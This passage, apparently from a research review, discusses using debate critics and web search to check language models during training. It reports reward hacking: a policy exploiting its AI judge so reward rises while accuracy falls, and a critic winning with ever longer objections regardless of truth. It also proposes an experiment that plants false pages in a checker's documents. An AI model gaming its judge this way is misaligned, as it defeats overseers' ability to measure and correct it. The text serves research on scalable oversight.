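Another remedy is to train a critic to argue against the model's answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one model at Google DeepMind play two roles. As the solver, it answered a mathematics problem, and as the critic, it argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether the answer was right. The solver's reward $r$ was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was $1 - r$.

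Without a critic, the policy soon learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge stayed reliable for much longer with a critic. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers directly. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer who can't measure accuracy wouldn't know when to stop training.

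The critic could also cheat. With no length limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which they acknowledge can prevent it from explaining a real flaw. They also report that in a similar experiment on easier problems, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

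Mathematics suits a critic because the flaw is on the page and the judge can rework the step. For a historical claim, a critic needs evidence. It could search for what the answer leaves out and quote the page that shows the light reached 20 miles only after 1954. This would help with wrong details, omitted qualifications and false causal links, but not with the opening date if every page the critic can find repeats the leaflet's date.

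Quotations make such a debate easier to judge. In the setting Chandna and colleagues adapted, software marks a quotation as verified only if it appears word for word in the story. The judge then knows the words are real, but they may still be unrepresentative, or their author may have been wrong.

Such debates have had mixed results. Kenton and colleagues summarise several studies in which debaters argued about a long story. Early debates between people didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. Later debates improved it when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were GPT-4. Khan and colleagues (2024) had good results when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Checking facts on the web resembles this case, since no judge can read everything. The simpler debate display that Jain and colleagues tested didn't help.

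A critic may also know no more than the judge. According to the same summary, Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This condition may be hard to meet for specialist claims.

### Are most errors easy to look up?

The strongest reason for optimism may be that subtle errors are a minority. Language models often get names, dates and numbers wrong, and a search can catch many of these mistakes. A checker that removed only these would still be valuable.

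Tian, Yu and colleagues (2024) provide some older support for this view in *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection*. They had language models judge statements collected by PolitiFact, a fact-checking website, with and without web search. Search raised the macro F1 score, which gives equal weight to true and false statements, from 58.9% to 71.7% for a later version of GPT-4, and by about 20 points for an earlier version on a smaller sample. It didn't help the weakest model, and it could do harm when some kinds of information were missing.

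Political statements often mix truth with misleading emphasis, which makes them harder to check than simple factual claims. Earlier systems still made many mistakes on them, even with search. Current models would surely do better, but it is plausible that search solves a large part of the problem and leaves the difficult cases unsolved.

The objection is that the remaining errors change during training. Most of the starting model's errors may be easy to catch, but training removes those first. In the earlier example, two thirds of the errors were obvious before checking and fewer than a quarter afterwards. A checker's accuracy on the starting model's answers therefore overstates its accuracy on the trained model's errors. How much this matters depends on whether the trained model makes subtle errors more often than before or just keeps making the same ones.

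### An experiment that would decide it

To find out, researchers could train copies of one model on the same questions, giving each copy one of three rewards: a judge without sources, a web checker, or a web checker with a critic that must quote its evidence. Each reward would need several training runs, because single runs have been unreliable in this field. The questions should come from subjects where specialists can consult archives, paid journals or original data that the checker can't reach.

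Specialists would then examine answers from the starting model and each trained model, without knowing which model wrote them. They would have no tight time limit and would record every error by type, including omissions. They should check a random sample of all answers as well as the ones that passed. Otherwise a model could seem to improve just because its worst answers were rejected.

The main result should be the number of subtle errors per hundred correct claims. Counting errors per answer would reward a model for saying less. The researchers should also report how many correct claims each answer makes and how often the model declines to answer.

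Researchers could put a false page into the checker's stored documents for each question in a random half of the set. If the trained model later repeats a page's false claim more often than a model trained without that page, the trained model has learned the error through the checker. This part needs no specialists, because the researchers know which claims they planted.

The study would be expensive but possible. It would need about 640 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 9% to 14% in the share of answers with a subtle error. At an hour per answer, comparing two models would take nearly 1,300 hours of specialists' time, about a third of the time WebGPT's raters spent on their comparisons.

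If subtle errors per hundred correct claims fall along with obvious ones, checking works on more than easy lookups. If they stay level, checking still removes obvious errors without making subtle ones more common. If they rise along with the reward, the policy is learning to make mistakes that the checker can't detect, and a developer would need outside audits to know when to stop training.
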